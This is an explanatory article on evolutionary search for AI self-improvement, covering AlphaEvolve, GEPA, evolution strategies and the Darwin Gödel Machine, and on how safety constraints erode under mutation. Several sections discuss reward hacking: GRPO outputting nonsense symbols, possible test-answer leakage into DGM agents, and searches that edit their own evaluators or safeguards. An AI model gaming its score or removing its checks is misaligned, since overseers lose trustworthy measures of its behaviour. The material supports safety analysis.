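# Evolutionary and genetic-programming methods for AI self-improvement, and keeping mutations within safety constraints

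## How evolutionary search works and where safety enters

Evolutionary computation is a family of search methods modelled on natural selection. An evolutionary search keeps a collection of candidate solutions, makes altered copies, scores them, and makes further copies of those that scored well. The method dates from the 1960s, and for most of its history the candidates were solutions such as circuit designs, schedules or formulas. Candidates can also be AI systems or parts of them, such as a learning rule, the weights of a neural network, the instructions in a language model's prompt, or the source code of an agent. If the AI system being evolved also produces the altered copies, or the evidence used to judge them, the search is a form of AI self-improvement.

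An evolutionary search reliably preserves only what its score depends on. Suppose an agent asks before it deletes files. Over many rounds of copying and altering, its descendants may lose this habit unless losing it lowers their score or the people running the search require the habit with a separate rule. Such a rule is a safety constraint, which every retained copy must satisfy no matter how well it performs.

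### The loop

A run starts from a population of variants, each one version of the program, prompt, model or agent under search. The initial population is usually random, though an engineer can seed it with designs that already work. An evaluator, such as a test suite, benchmark, simulator or judge, gives each variant a fitness, which is the number or set of numbers the search uses to compare variants. Selection then picks parents, favouring fitter variants. Variation operators create children by altering one parent (mutation) or combining two (crossover), and the children inherit whatever the operator leaves unchanged. The evaluator scores the children, some of them replace older members of the population, and the cycle repeats until a variant is good enough or the budget runs out. The outer loop is the part of the system that selects parents, scores variants and decides which to keep.

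In tournament selection, the most common kind in genetic programming, the outer loop draws a few variants at random and the fittest becomes a parent. Only the ranking of their scores matters, so one variant with a very high score cannot dominate the next generation, and mediocre variants still reproduce occasionally. Many systems add elitism, which *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes as retaining the best solution so far whether or not selection picked it. Elitism guards against losing progress, but it also keeps an unsafe variant with the top score until another variant beats it.

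Some systems draw parents from an archive of earlier variants as well as from the latest generation. With or without an archive, each variant has a lineage, the chain of ancestors and changes that led to it. Whitacre (2007), in *Adaptation and Self-Organization in Evolutionary Algorithms*, describes genetic hitchhiking, where early changes influence a population only through one important descendant. A harmful change could spread the same way, without ever raising fitness itself, because a useful change arrived later in the same lineage.

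### Strings, numbers and programs

The main branches share this loop but differ in what they store and how they alter it. A genetic algorithm typically works on fixed-length strings, where mutation changes a symbol and crossover splices two strings. An evolution strategy mutates lists of real numbers by adding random noise, often adjusting the size of the noise as it runs, so it suits neural-network weights well. Genetic programming works on programs. According to *Evolutionary Computation in High Energy Physics* (2008), it searches for a program that solves the problem, while the older methods search for the solution itself.

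Genetic programming usually stores a program as a tree. The expression x+1 is a plus sign at the root with two leaves below it, x and 1. Subtree mutation picks a random point in the tree, cuts off everything below it and grows a random replacement. Subtree crossover picks a point in each of two parents and replaces the first parent's branch with a copy of the second's. Traditionally, crossover makes about 90 per cent of the children and mutation around 1 per cent.

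Whether the search stores its candidates as network weights or as code affects safety. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evolution through Large Models* that a small enough change to a network's weights can predictably produce a small change in its behavior, while a code edit is a discrete change that often alters the program's function dramatically. A parent's clean test record is therefore probably weaker evidence about its child when the search edits code. Even with weights, the record is not proof, because small changes add up over generations.

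### When a language model writes the mutation

A random operator changes a program without using any information about its purpose. *Decision Tree Induction Through LLMs via Semantically-Aware Evolution* (2025) describes the classical operators as uniform draws, in which every tree that the operator can reach from the parents is equally likely. A language model used as the operator makes some edits more likely than others. It reads the parent and an instruction such as "make a small change", then writes an edit that its training makes probable.

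Lehman and Jain's team compared random mutation with mutation by a language model on a small function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. They planted up to five bugs in it (four misnamed variables and a wrong divisor) and tested whether a single mutation could fix them all. Random mutation's chance of success fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and it never fixed all five in 100,000 trials. A language model with 300 million parameters, trained on human programmers' code edits, could fix all five in one step. That model is tiny by present standards, so the result is better read as a lower bound on what language models can do.

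The gain has a safety implication that the experiment did not examine. An operator that can make five linked repairs at once can presumably also remove a safeguard by rewriting the check, the function that calls it and the test that covers it. A random operator would almost never make all three changes at once.

Lopsided draws can also limit the variety of programs a search reaches. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed selection and had a language model mutate a program 300 times in a row, accepting every valid result. They tested 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs, in a small language for steering an agent around a grid. To separate real novelty from cosmetic change, they counted skeletons, which are program structures with the specific actions, directions and sensor tests blanked out. The median chain of language-model mutations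 visited about 10 skeletons, compared with about 143 for random subtree mutation on the same starting programs.

The effect depends heavily on the model and the wording of the instruction. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the instruction "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" gave an average of 140 skeletons per chain, while "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" gave 1.7. Across seven models, the count ranged from one skeleton (Claude Sonnet 4) to 225 (GPT-5 Mini with reasoning), though Gurkan and colleagues ran each model on only four prompts, without repeats, and the whole study uses one toy language. It also remains open whether selection would stop a model from repeating the same few skeletons. If a search with a language-model operator has produced no unsafe variants, one explanation is that the search has covered very few kinds of program. Unsafe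 variants could then appear after a change of model or a reworded instruction, even if the task stays the same.

Besides mutation, language models can perform crossover and write the test cases. *Genetic Programming with Transformer-Based Mutation for Approximate Circuit Design* (2026) lists test-case writing as a supporting role, separate from mutation. A model that writes the test cases becomes part of the evaluator.

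### What can evolve in an AI system

In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write an agent at time t as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights of the underlying model and Σ is the scaffold, the apparatus that turns the model into an agent. The scaffold consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. They count an update as self-improvement if the signal behind it came from the agent's own running and the change lasts beyond the current task, so notes that the agent discards when a job ends do not count. A search can act on any of the following.

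- The learning rule, the procedure that turns data into weight changes. The effect of a mutation here appears only after someone trains a model with the new rule.
- The weights themselves.
- The prompt. This is cheap to change and easy to read, and a lost sentence may be a lost safety instruction.
- The scaffold as a whole, including the code that calls tools and stores memories. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own source code, is the best-known case.
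- The evaluator. If the tests or the judge can change, then a rising score may mean better variants or a more lenient judge, and the score alone cannot settle which.
- The improver, meaning whatever writes the mutations. Lehman and colleagues proposed fine-tuning the mutating model on those of its edits that had succeeded, so that the operator improves along with the programs it edits.

Ren and colleagues include safety constraints in the fourth part of the scaffold, control logic, along with routing and scheduling. In an agent built that way, a search allowed to edit the whole scaffold can also edit the constraints.

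Researchers have long tried to build programs that change how they improve. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO program of the early 1980s stored its own problem-solving rules as data, so that rules could rewrite rules. According to Ren and colleagues, its success depended heavily on a human user who interpreted the output and pruned rules that had become useless. Newer systems automate more of that pruning, but not every automated loop improves its own ability to improve. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey that has not been peer reviewed, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) reserve the word "recursive" for gains that strengthen the capacity to produce later gains. They conclude that some systems do this in limited settings, but that no study yet establishes unrestricted or reliably accelerating improvement. Most evolutionary searches use a fixed procedure to optimise something, but the safety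 problem still arises, as even a very small search shows.

### Two safe parents and an unsafe child

Suppose the goal is a program that computes x²+x for x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The right answers are 0, 2, 6 and 12. Fitness is the total error, the sum of the absolute differences between the program's outputs and those answers, so lower is better.

One parent, x·x, returns 0, 1, 4 and 9, with errors of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and a total error of 6. The other, x+1, returns 1, 2, 3 and 4, with errors of 1, 0, 3 and 8 and a total error of 12.

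Crossover replaces a subtree of the parent, x+1, with a subtree of the donor, x·x. Each tree has three points to choose from, so there are nine equally likely combinations. Some produce the same child, so there are only six distinct children.

| Child | Combinations (of 9) | Outputs at 0, 1, 2, 3 | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 14 |
| x+1 | 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 12 |
| x+x | 2 | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 8 |
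| x·x | 1 | 0, 1, 4, 9 | 6 |
| x·x+1 | 1 | 1, 2, 5, 10 | 4 |
| x+x·x | 1 | 0, 2, 6, 12 | 0 |

The last child comes from replacing the leaf 1 with the whole of x·x. It is perfect because the cut happened to join the useful half of each parent.

We can add a safety constraint that the output must never go above 10, perhaps because it sets the pressure in a valve. Both parents satisfy the constraint, with highest outputs of 9 and 4, and so do eight of the nine combinations. The exception is x+x·x, which returns 12 at x = 3, and selection on error will pick this child.

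Two safe parents can therefore have an unsafe child, even when neither passes on a faulty part. The squared term and x each stay within the limit on their own, but their sum does not. Even if both parents passed a safety check, the child needs its own, unless someone can show that the operator could not have broken the property.

The clash comes from the task rather than the crossover. The target is 12 at x = 3, so a perfect score requires a violation, and any search that gets good enough at this task will produce one. Even the "safe" parent x·x returns 16 at x = 4, and it passed the safety check because nobody tested that input.

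### Constraints and scores

A variant is feasible if it satisfies all the constraints. In the example, E is a program's total error and V is the amount by which its highest output exceeds 10. Treating safety as a constraint means minimising E among programs with V = 0. The best child is then x·x+1, with an error of 4 and a highest output of exactly 10.

When safety is a score, good enough performance can outweigh a violation, which a constraint would not allow. Suppose the search minimises E + w·V, where the weight w sets the penalty for each unit of excess. With w = 1, the unsafe but otherwise perfect child scores 0 + 2 = 2 and beats x·x+1, which scores 4. The order reverses only when w is above 2, and nobody could have known that threshold before seeing the children. Scores are still useful because they show which of two failing programs is closer to passing.

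A threshold turns a score into a pass-or-fail constraint, such as "refuses at least 99 of these 100 harmful requests". That constraint guarantees behaviour only on those 100 requests.

Constraints can act at three places in the loop, and the older literature describes techniques for each. Whitacre's survey of evolutionary algorithms lists repair, penalty functions, stochastic ranking and the rejection of infeasible solutions.

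Safety can first enter at variation, where the operator either cannot produce a forbidden program or repairs it before passing it on. Grammars and type systems do this for real code. In the example, the engineer could wrap every program in min(·, 10), which caps the output at 10. Crossover then yields min(x+x·x, 10), with outputs of 0, 2, 6 and 10 and an error of 2, the lowest possible for a program that obeys the limit. Acting this early is useful because scoring a program generally means running it. If the valve is real, a check that waits for the evaluator's results happens only after a forbidden program has already operated the valve.

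When safety is enforced at selection, unsafe variants are still created and scored, but they have fewer offspring or none. Penalties such as w·V apply at this stage, as do methods that keep safety and performance as separate objectives. Stochastic ranking lets infeasible solutions compete on performance alone with a recommended probability of 0.45, so safety counts in only some of the comparisons. That may be reasonable for a simulated bridge, but it is harder to defend for an agent with network access.

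The third place where safety enters is the admission gate, a pass-or-fail check that a variant must clear before the outer loop stores it or anyone deploys it. Gurkan and colleagues used a modest gate that required each program their model wrote to have valid syntax, use only permitted commands and have consistent types. Programs that failed went back to the model with the reason, up to five times. This kind of check can happen before the program first runs because it only examines the code. Checking behaviour requires running the program, preferably in an environment that contains any damage.

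The rejected child x+x·x is one edit away from min(x+x·x, 10), the best program that the limit allows. A gate before the archive discards this stepping stone, while a gate only before deployment keeps it but lets an unsafe program keep producing children.

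## Evolving learning algorithms, prompts and model weights

The searches that have improved real AI systems run the same loop on larger objects than a formula for a valve. The object determines what a mutation looks like and how much computation it takes to score one. Testing a prompt takes a few model calls, but testing a learning algorithm means training a model with it, so researchers search on small models and hope the result carries over to large ones.

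### Learning algorithms

In AutoML-Zero, which Real, Liang, So and Le published at Google in 2020, each variant was a program with three functions. The setup function filled a small memory with starting values, the predict function turned an input into an output, and the learn function changed the memory after the program received the right answer. All three started empty. Mutation inserted or deleted an instruction, changed one of its arguments, or rewrote a whole function at random. Programs could use only basic operations on numbers, vectors and matrices. The evaluator trained each variant on labelled examples of a small classification task, then measured its accuracy on new ones.

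The search first found linear models, then two-layer neural networks that learn by gradient descent, and later refinements such as normalised gradients. Researchers already knew these techniques, but the search did not start with them as ready-made parts. Useful programs are so rare among random ones that the search could run enough attempts only on tiny tasks.

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched for one part of the learning rule, the optimiser. An optimiser turns gradients, which indicate how the error changes as each weight changes, into actual weight updates. Their search started from AdamW, a standard optimiser, and mutated its statements. Variants that won on small models often did badly on larger ones, so the team retested promising variants on progressively bigger tasks. They then removed redundant statements by hand and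 arrived at Lion:

c = β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g

w ← w − η·(sign(c) + λ·w)

m ← β₂·m + (1 − β₂)·g

Here w is a weight, g its gradient, m a running average of past gradients, η the learning rate and λ the strength of a pull towards zero. β₁ and β₂ control how much past gradients count. Because Lion uses only the sign of c, every weight moves the same distance η at each step, apart from the pull towards zero. Lion raised the ImageNet accuracy of some image models by up to 2 percentage points and matched or beat Adam on language modelling, though its advantage was smaller when training batches were small.

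Both searches scored candidates only on predictive performance, so nothing protected other properties of the trained models, such as how well their refusal of harmful requests persists through later training.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2024) described FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. The user writes an evaluator and a program with one function left to evolve. FunSearch prompts a language model with earlier versions of that function, sorted by score, and the model writes the next version. FunSearch runs it, discards it if it fails, and otherwise stores it with its score for use in later prompts.

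AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch. The paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that FunSearch evolved 10 to 20 lines of Python, required evaluations to finish within 20 minutes on one processor, and used millions of model samples. AlphaEvolve can edit files of several hundred lines in any language, run evaluations for hours on specialised chips, and succeed with thousands of samples. It also performs better with better underlying language models, whereas FunSearch did not benefit from larger ones.

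1. A sampler draws a parent program from the database, along with other programs to serve as inspiration. It builds a prompt from their code, their scores, the task instructions and any background material the user has added, such as equations or papers.
2. A language model proposes an edit as a series of search-and-replace blocks, each giving the exact text to find and the text to put in its place. The 2025 system used Gemini 2.0 Flash for volume and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ideas. The user marks which regions of the code may change.
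3. The evaluator runs the child in stages. A quick, small test catches broken programs, and only children that do well enough go on to harder tests. This matters when a full evaluation can take around 100 hours of computing.
4. The database stores the child with its scores and outputs. Its design draws on MAP-Elites, a method that keeps the best variant of each kind as well as the best overall, and on separate populations that evolve side by side.

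The staged tests save compute, but a safety test in the last stage checks only the variants that performed well earlier, and by then the evaluator has already run all the others.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides the evaluator, and that this is much of the difficulty. In the search for faster matrix multiplication, an almost correct solution is useless, so the evaluator rounded every entry to the nearest whole or half number before checking that the solution was exact. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. The evolved search program that found it was 15 mutations away from its starting point.

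A language model can also grade qualities that are hard to express in code, such as simplicity. AlphaEvolve can include that grade among a program's scores or use it to discard programs that fail the criterion.

To test whether evolution was contributing, Novikov and colleagues gave the language model the same initial program every time instead of letting it build on earlier successes. Results were clearly worse on both problems they tried, averaged over three runs per setting. The approach also works outside Google, where *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

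### AlphaEvolve's effects on Google's AI development

Google's data centres use a scheduler called Borg to assign jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory can't take more work even if half its processors are idle, so a poor assignment strands resources. AlphaEvolve evolved the function that ranks the machines available for a job:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processing capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. The last two terms add up to their minimum of 2 when c and m are equal, which favors machines that the job would fill evenly. For example, a job might need 2 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 8 processors and 16 gigabytes free, both shares are 0.25 and the score is −2.5. On a machine with 4 processors and 32 gigabytes free, the shares are 0.5 and 0.125 and the score is −4.875,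 so Borg would choose the first machine.

Novikov and colleagues report that the function recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's fleet-wide computing resources. They tested it in a simulator and on recent workloads not used in the search before rolling it out, and measurements after deployment agreed with the tests. Google chose it over a neural-network policy partly because engineers could read it. A bad version might waste capacity, but it could not send a job to a machine unable to run it, because the function only ranks machines that Borg has already found capable.

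The most direct link to self-improvement comes from AlphaEvolve's work on a kernel, a low-level program for a chip, that multiplies matrices during the training of Google's Gemini models. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule for dividing each multiplication into pieces, which sped the kernel up by 23 per cent on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. Gemini also writes AlphaEvolve's mutations, so it helped to shorten its own training. The two figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5 per cent of training time, which is the most that speeding it up could save. Any large further gains have to come from other parts of training.

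AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a kernel for another core operation in language models, by about 32 per cent in one configuration. It removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's AI chips, a change that had to pass formal checks. Google's sources differ on how much engineering time AlphaEvolve saved on the matrix kernel. Novikov and colleagues compare days of automated experiments with several months of engineering, while Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), compares them with weeks of engineering.

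A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core component of the company's infrastructure. Engineers regularly use it to help design the next generation of Google's AI chips. In two days it found better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, work that had previously taken people months. It cut the extra data written by Spanner, Google's database, by 20 per cent. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. Google DeepMind also lists "critical safety mitigations for frontier AI models" among the uses, but does not describe any.

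This is a company's account of its own product, and it gives no failure rate or updated figure for Gemini's training time. It supports the claim that AlphaEvolve has moved from experiments into routine engineering, but it can't show whether the improvements to Google's AI development are speeding up.

Human work on the evaluator is also easy to overlook. According to the 2025 announcement, most of its mathematical experiments took hours to set up. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that subject experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. Both can be true, because a first evaluator is quick to write but its gaps show only after the search has run. If experts find the constraints of a well-defined mathematical problem this hard to state in advance, safety constraints on an agent's behaviour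 are unlikely to be easier.

### Prompts

In Promptbreeder, which Fernando and colleagues introduced in 2023, each variant contains task prompts, which are instructions for a language model to solve a problem, and a mutation prompt, which is an instruction for rewriting the task prompts. A variant's fitness is its accuracy on a batch of training questions. Promptbreeder also mutates the mutation prompts, so variants with mutation prompts that produce better task prompts tend to spread.

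*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) improves prompts using transcripts and written feedback from tests as well as scores. It works on systems with several modules, such as one that writes search queries and another that answers from the results, each with its own prompt. GEPA picks a parent system and one of its modules, then runs the parent on a small batch of examples. A language model reads the full transcripts and the evaluator's written feedback, such as an error message or a list of missing documents, then works out what went wrong and rewrites that module's prompt. If the child beats its parent on the same batch, GEPA stores it and scores it on a larger validation set. GEPA can also perform crossover by taking some modules' prompts from one lineage and the rest from another.

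GEPA chooses parents by their results on individual examples instead of by their average score. For example, three prompts might have the following results on four validation examples.

| Prompt | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

GEPA keeps every prompt that has the best score on at least one example, then drops any that another prompt equals or beats on every example. It drops C because A scores at least as well on all four examples. A is among the best on three examples and B on one, so GEPA draws A as a parent with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. A search that always chose the prompt with the best average score would never build on B and would lose whatever in B solves example 4.

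At the end of the run, however, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average score. If example 4 is the only test of a safety rule, GEPA keeps B as a parent during the search but still returns A, which breaks the rule. A deployment gate that requires a pass on example 4 would prevent this.

In the first version of their paper, Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes a model's weights. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Across four tasks, GEPA outperformed GRPO by 10 per cent on average while using up to 35 times fewer trial runs. In one task, a system had to consult an outside model without revealing the user's private details. The score combined answer quality with the amount leaked, so privacy counted towards fitness, but a prompt could still offset a leak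 with better answers.

### Weights

Evolution strategies adjust a model's weights without computing gradients. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied one to all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. In each round they made N copies of the model, added random noise to every weight of each copy, and scored the copies on the task. The update was

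θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + α · (1/N) · Σ Zₙ·εₙ

where θ is the full list of weights, εₙ is the noise in copy n before scaling, and α sets the step size. Each copy had weights θₜ₋₁ + σ·εₙ, with σ setting how far the copies stray. Zₙ is the copy's reward minus the average reward in that round, divided by the standard deviation.

Suppose a model has one weight and two copies, with noise values of +1.2 and −0.4 and rewards of 0.6 and 0.4. The rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so Z is +1 for the first copy and −1 for the second. With α = 0.0005, the weight increases by 0.0005 × ½ × (1.2 + 0.4) = 0.0004, which moves it towards the copy with the higher reward.

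The new model blends the noise from all the copies and generally differs from every one of them. The evaluator has therefore not scored it when the update happens, and safety tests on the copies do not establish that it is safe.

Qiu and colleagues trained models on Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. They compared evolution strategies with GRPO and with PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method. The figures below are percentages of puzzles solved.

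| Model | Before training | Better of PPO and GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

A population of 30 copies was enough, whereas earlier work on far smaller networks had used 10,000 or more. The size of evolution strategies' advantage over reinforcement learning is disputed. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports evolution strategies within 3 to 4 percentage points of GRPO and did not reproduce a large lead on Countdown. It suggests that differences in GRPO implementations, settings or evaluation methods may explain the discrepancy. The safer conclusion is that the two methods are roughly competitive on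 tasks of this kind.

The other obstacle was the amount of computation, since every copy needs noise for every weight. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called EGGROLL that reduces it. For a weight matrix with m rows and n columns, EGGROLL draws two thin matrices, A with m rows and B with n rows, each r columns wide. The noise is ABᵀ divided by √r. With r = 1, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs 8,192 random numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Training ran about a hundred times faster for billion-parameter models with large populations. Sarkar and colleagues also trained a small language model from scratch using populations of over a million.

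Such simple noise reduces accuracy only slightly. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that it adds only 0.098 per cent to the sampling variance at a width of 4,096, under a simplified model of the fitness function. They also halved the number of evaluations per noise direction and tested the change on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The modified method did significantly better than the original in 11 of 14 comparisons at equal running time, and significantly worse in none.

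It is less settled whether evolution strategies preserve a model's other abilities. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) recounts a finding that they caused far more forgetting than GRPO in two small models, with the explanation that they make larger changes spread over more of the weights. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) disputes that explanation and attributes the losses to overfitting, meaning the model adapted too closely to its training examples. In its experiments with appropriate settings, abilities outside the training task largely survived even though the weights changed a lot. If that is right, forgetting is avoidable, but someone still has to measure the other abilities, including safety behaviour, to know whether the settings are appropriate.

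### Do evolution strategies hack rewards less?

Qiu and colleagues also claim that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking, a form of objective hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Their evidence is one experiment, in which they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to give concise answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer, regardless of whether the answer was right.

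GRPO sometimes hacked the reward by producing short strings of meaningless symbols. Evolution strategies reached similar rewards without doing this. The hacking occurred when GRPO had no penalty, or only a weak one, on KL divergence, which measures how far a model's output probabilities have drifted from those of the original model. A stronger penalty stopped it. Reinforcement learning can therefore avoid hacking this reward, but in this experiment GRPO needed a safeguard that evolution strategies did not. Doing without the penalty is useful because finding the right one takes time.

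The sample is also small, as the main comparison has two settings for evolution strategies with four runs each. None of the eight runs produced a hack, but at 95 per cent confidence the true hacking rate could still be as high as about 30 per cent per run, assuming the runs are independent and equally likely to produce a hack.

Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that evolution strategies optimise the average reward of a neighbourhood of models, and a hack that depends on exact weights would fail in most of the noisy copies. This should help against fragile hacks, but probably not against robust ones. A model that has learned to answer every question with one short word would keep doing so after a little noise was added to its weights, so every copy would get the reward. The protection also depends on the amount of noise. Sarkar and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness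 conditions, if the noise shrinks fast enough relative to the number of weights, the update approaches the ordinary gradient of the fitness. In that regime, little remains of the averaging that is supposed to screen out hacks.

The other explanation is that GRPO samples each word at random and can happen to produce a rewarded nonsense symbol, while Qiu's noisy copies always output their most probable word. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because both differences were present. A better test would use a reward with a tempting and robust loophole, such as a coding task where the model can pass by memorising the tests, and give both methods the same tuning budget. Until someone runs it, a team that switches to evolution strategies has little reason to relax its checks on the reward.

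### Merging models

Evolution can also combine the weights of existing models. In *Evolutionary optimization of model merging recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2025) evolved the recipe for a merge while leaving the original models unchanged. One kind of recipe sets how much each source model contributes to each layer of the merged model. Another sets the order in which data passes through layers from different models. The evaluator builds and tests each merged model, so the search needs no gradient training.

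They merged a Japanese language model with two English models specialised in mathematics, using accuracy on Japanese maths problems as the fitness measure. The best source model solved 30 per cent of the test problems, and a merged model of the same size solved 52 per cent. Merging is a large-scale form of crossover so, as in the valve example, safe source models do not guarantee a safe merged model.

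### Better components and better improvers

Most of these searches produce something useful without changing the search itself. Lion trains other models, but it did not change the procedure that found it. AutoML-Zero's programs and merged models also left the searches that produced them unchanged. GEPA improves the prompts of the system under test, but the language model's instruction for reflecting on failures stays fixed.

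To get better at finding improvements, a search has to change how it makes or chooses variants. As Ren and colleagues recount, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1987 that evolution should act on learning procedures as well as on the solutions they produce. Promptbreeder does this on a small scale by evolving its mutation prompts. AlphaEvolve can also have the language model suggest instructions for its own prompts, which the system evolves in a separate database. When Novikov and colleagues switched this option off in the matrix-multiplication task, results got worse. This is reasonable evidence that evolving the prompts made the system better at finding improvements within one run on one problem, although the outer loop and the evaluator stayed the same.

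AlphaEvolve could also improve itself more slowly by speeding up Gemini training, since faster training could lead to better Gemini models, which would then write better mutations. Novikov and colleagues describe the gains so far as moderate and say the feedback loop takes months. Ten successive savings of 1 per cent would cut training time by just under 10 per cent. Novikov and colleagues also suggest training future models on AlphaEvolve's output, which could strengthen the loop much more, but in 2025 they had only proposed this.

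The distinction affects how long a safety check remains valid. Engineers can inspect Borg's ranking function once, and it stays as they approved it until someone replaces it. When the improver itself changes, its past edits become a weaker guide to its next ones. Gurkan and colleagues' experiments showed how much rewording a few instructions can change a language model's mutations. Evolving the mutation prompt rewords those instructions repeatedly, and an agent that edits its own code can also change everything else about how it makes the next edit.

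## Agents that rewrite their own code

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from the early 2000s, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible for real agents, so the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (DGM; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead tests each change by running the new agent on a coding benchmark, then stores that agent in an archive. DGM evolves the coding agent's scaffold and leaves the language model's weights frozen.

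In DGM, the agent that solves the benchmark tasks also edits its own code. Zhang's team reasoned that self-modification is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at improving itself. The main dispute about DGM is whether this happened.

### One iteration

DGM starts from one deliberately simple agent with two tools. One runs shell commands, and the other views files and can only overwrite them whole. Each iteration begins by drawing a parent from the archive with probability proportional to

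w = σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c)

Here s is the share of benchmark tasks the agent solved, c is the number of its children that can still edit code, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

Suppose agent A solves 50 per cent of tasks and has four working children, while agent B solves 30 per cent and has none. A's weight is σ(0)/5 = 0.5/5 = 0.10, and B's is σ(−2)/1 = 0.12. If the archive held only these two, DGM would pick B about 54 per cent of the time despite its lower score. Even an agent that solved nothing would have a weight of about 0.007 before its first child, so every lineage, including an unsafe one, keeps some chance of continuing.

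DGM then usually picks one of the parent's failed tasks at random. A separate reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, receives the agent's code, the log of the failed attempt, the patch the agent submitted, and the benchmark's hidden tests with their results. DGM prompts o1 to propose one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, written as a feature request, rather than a fix for that task. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026), a reanalysis of DGM's public logs, reports that some iterations instead used a goal DGM's designers had written in advance, such as reducing the number of empty patches.

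Showing o1 the hidden tests makes cheating possible, because o1's request could put test answers into the agent's code. Zhang's team checked the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this, though a separate DGM experiment did produce objective hacking.

The parent implements the request by editing a copy of its own code, which becomes the child. The parent does not see the failure that prompted the request. The child first attempts 10 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from Python software projects. If it can still edit a codebase, it attempts 50 more. A child that solves over 40 per cent of those 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140.

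A child agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, whatever its score. This requirement preserves the agent's ability to keep evolving but does not test any safety property. For safety, Zhang's team relied on isolated containers, time limits and human monitoring, and reported no harmful behaviour in these runs. The agent also could not edit the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

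### Results with 2024–2025 models

After 80 iterations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent's SWE-bench score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. The run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score with OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on the tasks used during the search, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark figure is the better estimate because selection favours agents that happen to suit the search tasks.

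Many of the improvements were ordinary software engineering. DGM let the agent view selected lines and replace specific text, whereas the original tool rewrote the entire file. Later agents made several attempts at a task and had another model choose the best one.

Zhang's team also ran versions with parts of the method removed. The table gives the percentage of search tasks that the best agent solved.

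| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full DGM | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Best-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| No archive, latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

Without an archive, one bad edit handicaps every later agent. The archive also lets the search build on weaker agents, and the best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored below their own parents.

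The version in which the starting agent makes every edit is the most direct test of self-improvement. It still improved a lot, but it stalled earlier than full DGM. Three runs of full DGM on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead over 28.0 per cent is probably more than luck. The SWE-bench comparison used only one run of each version.

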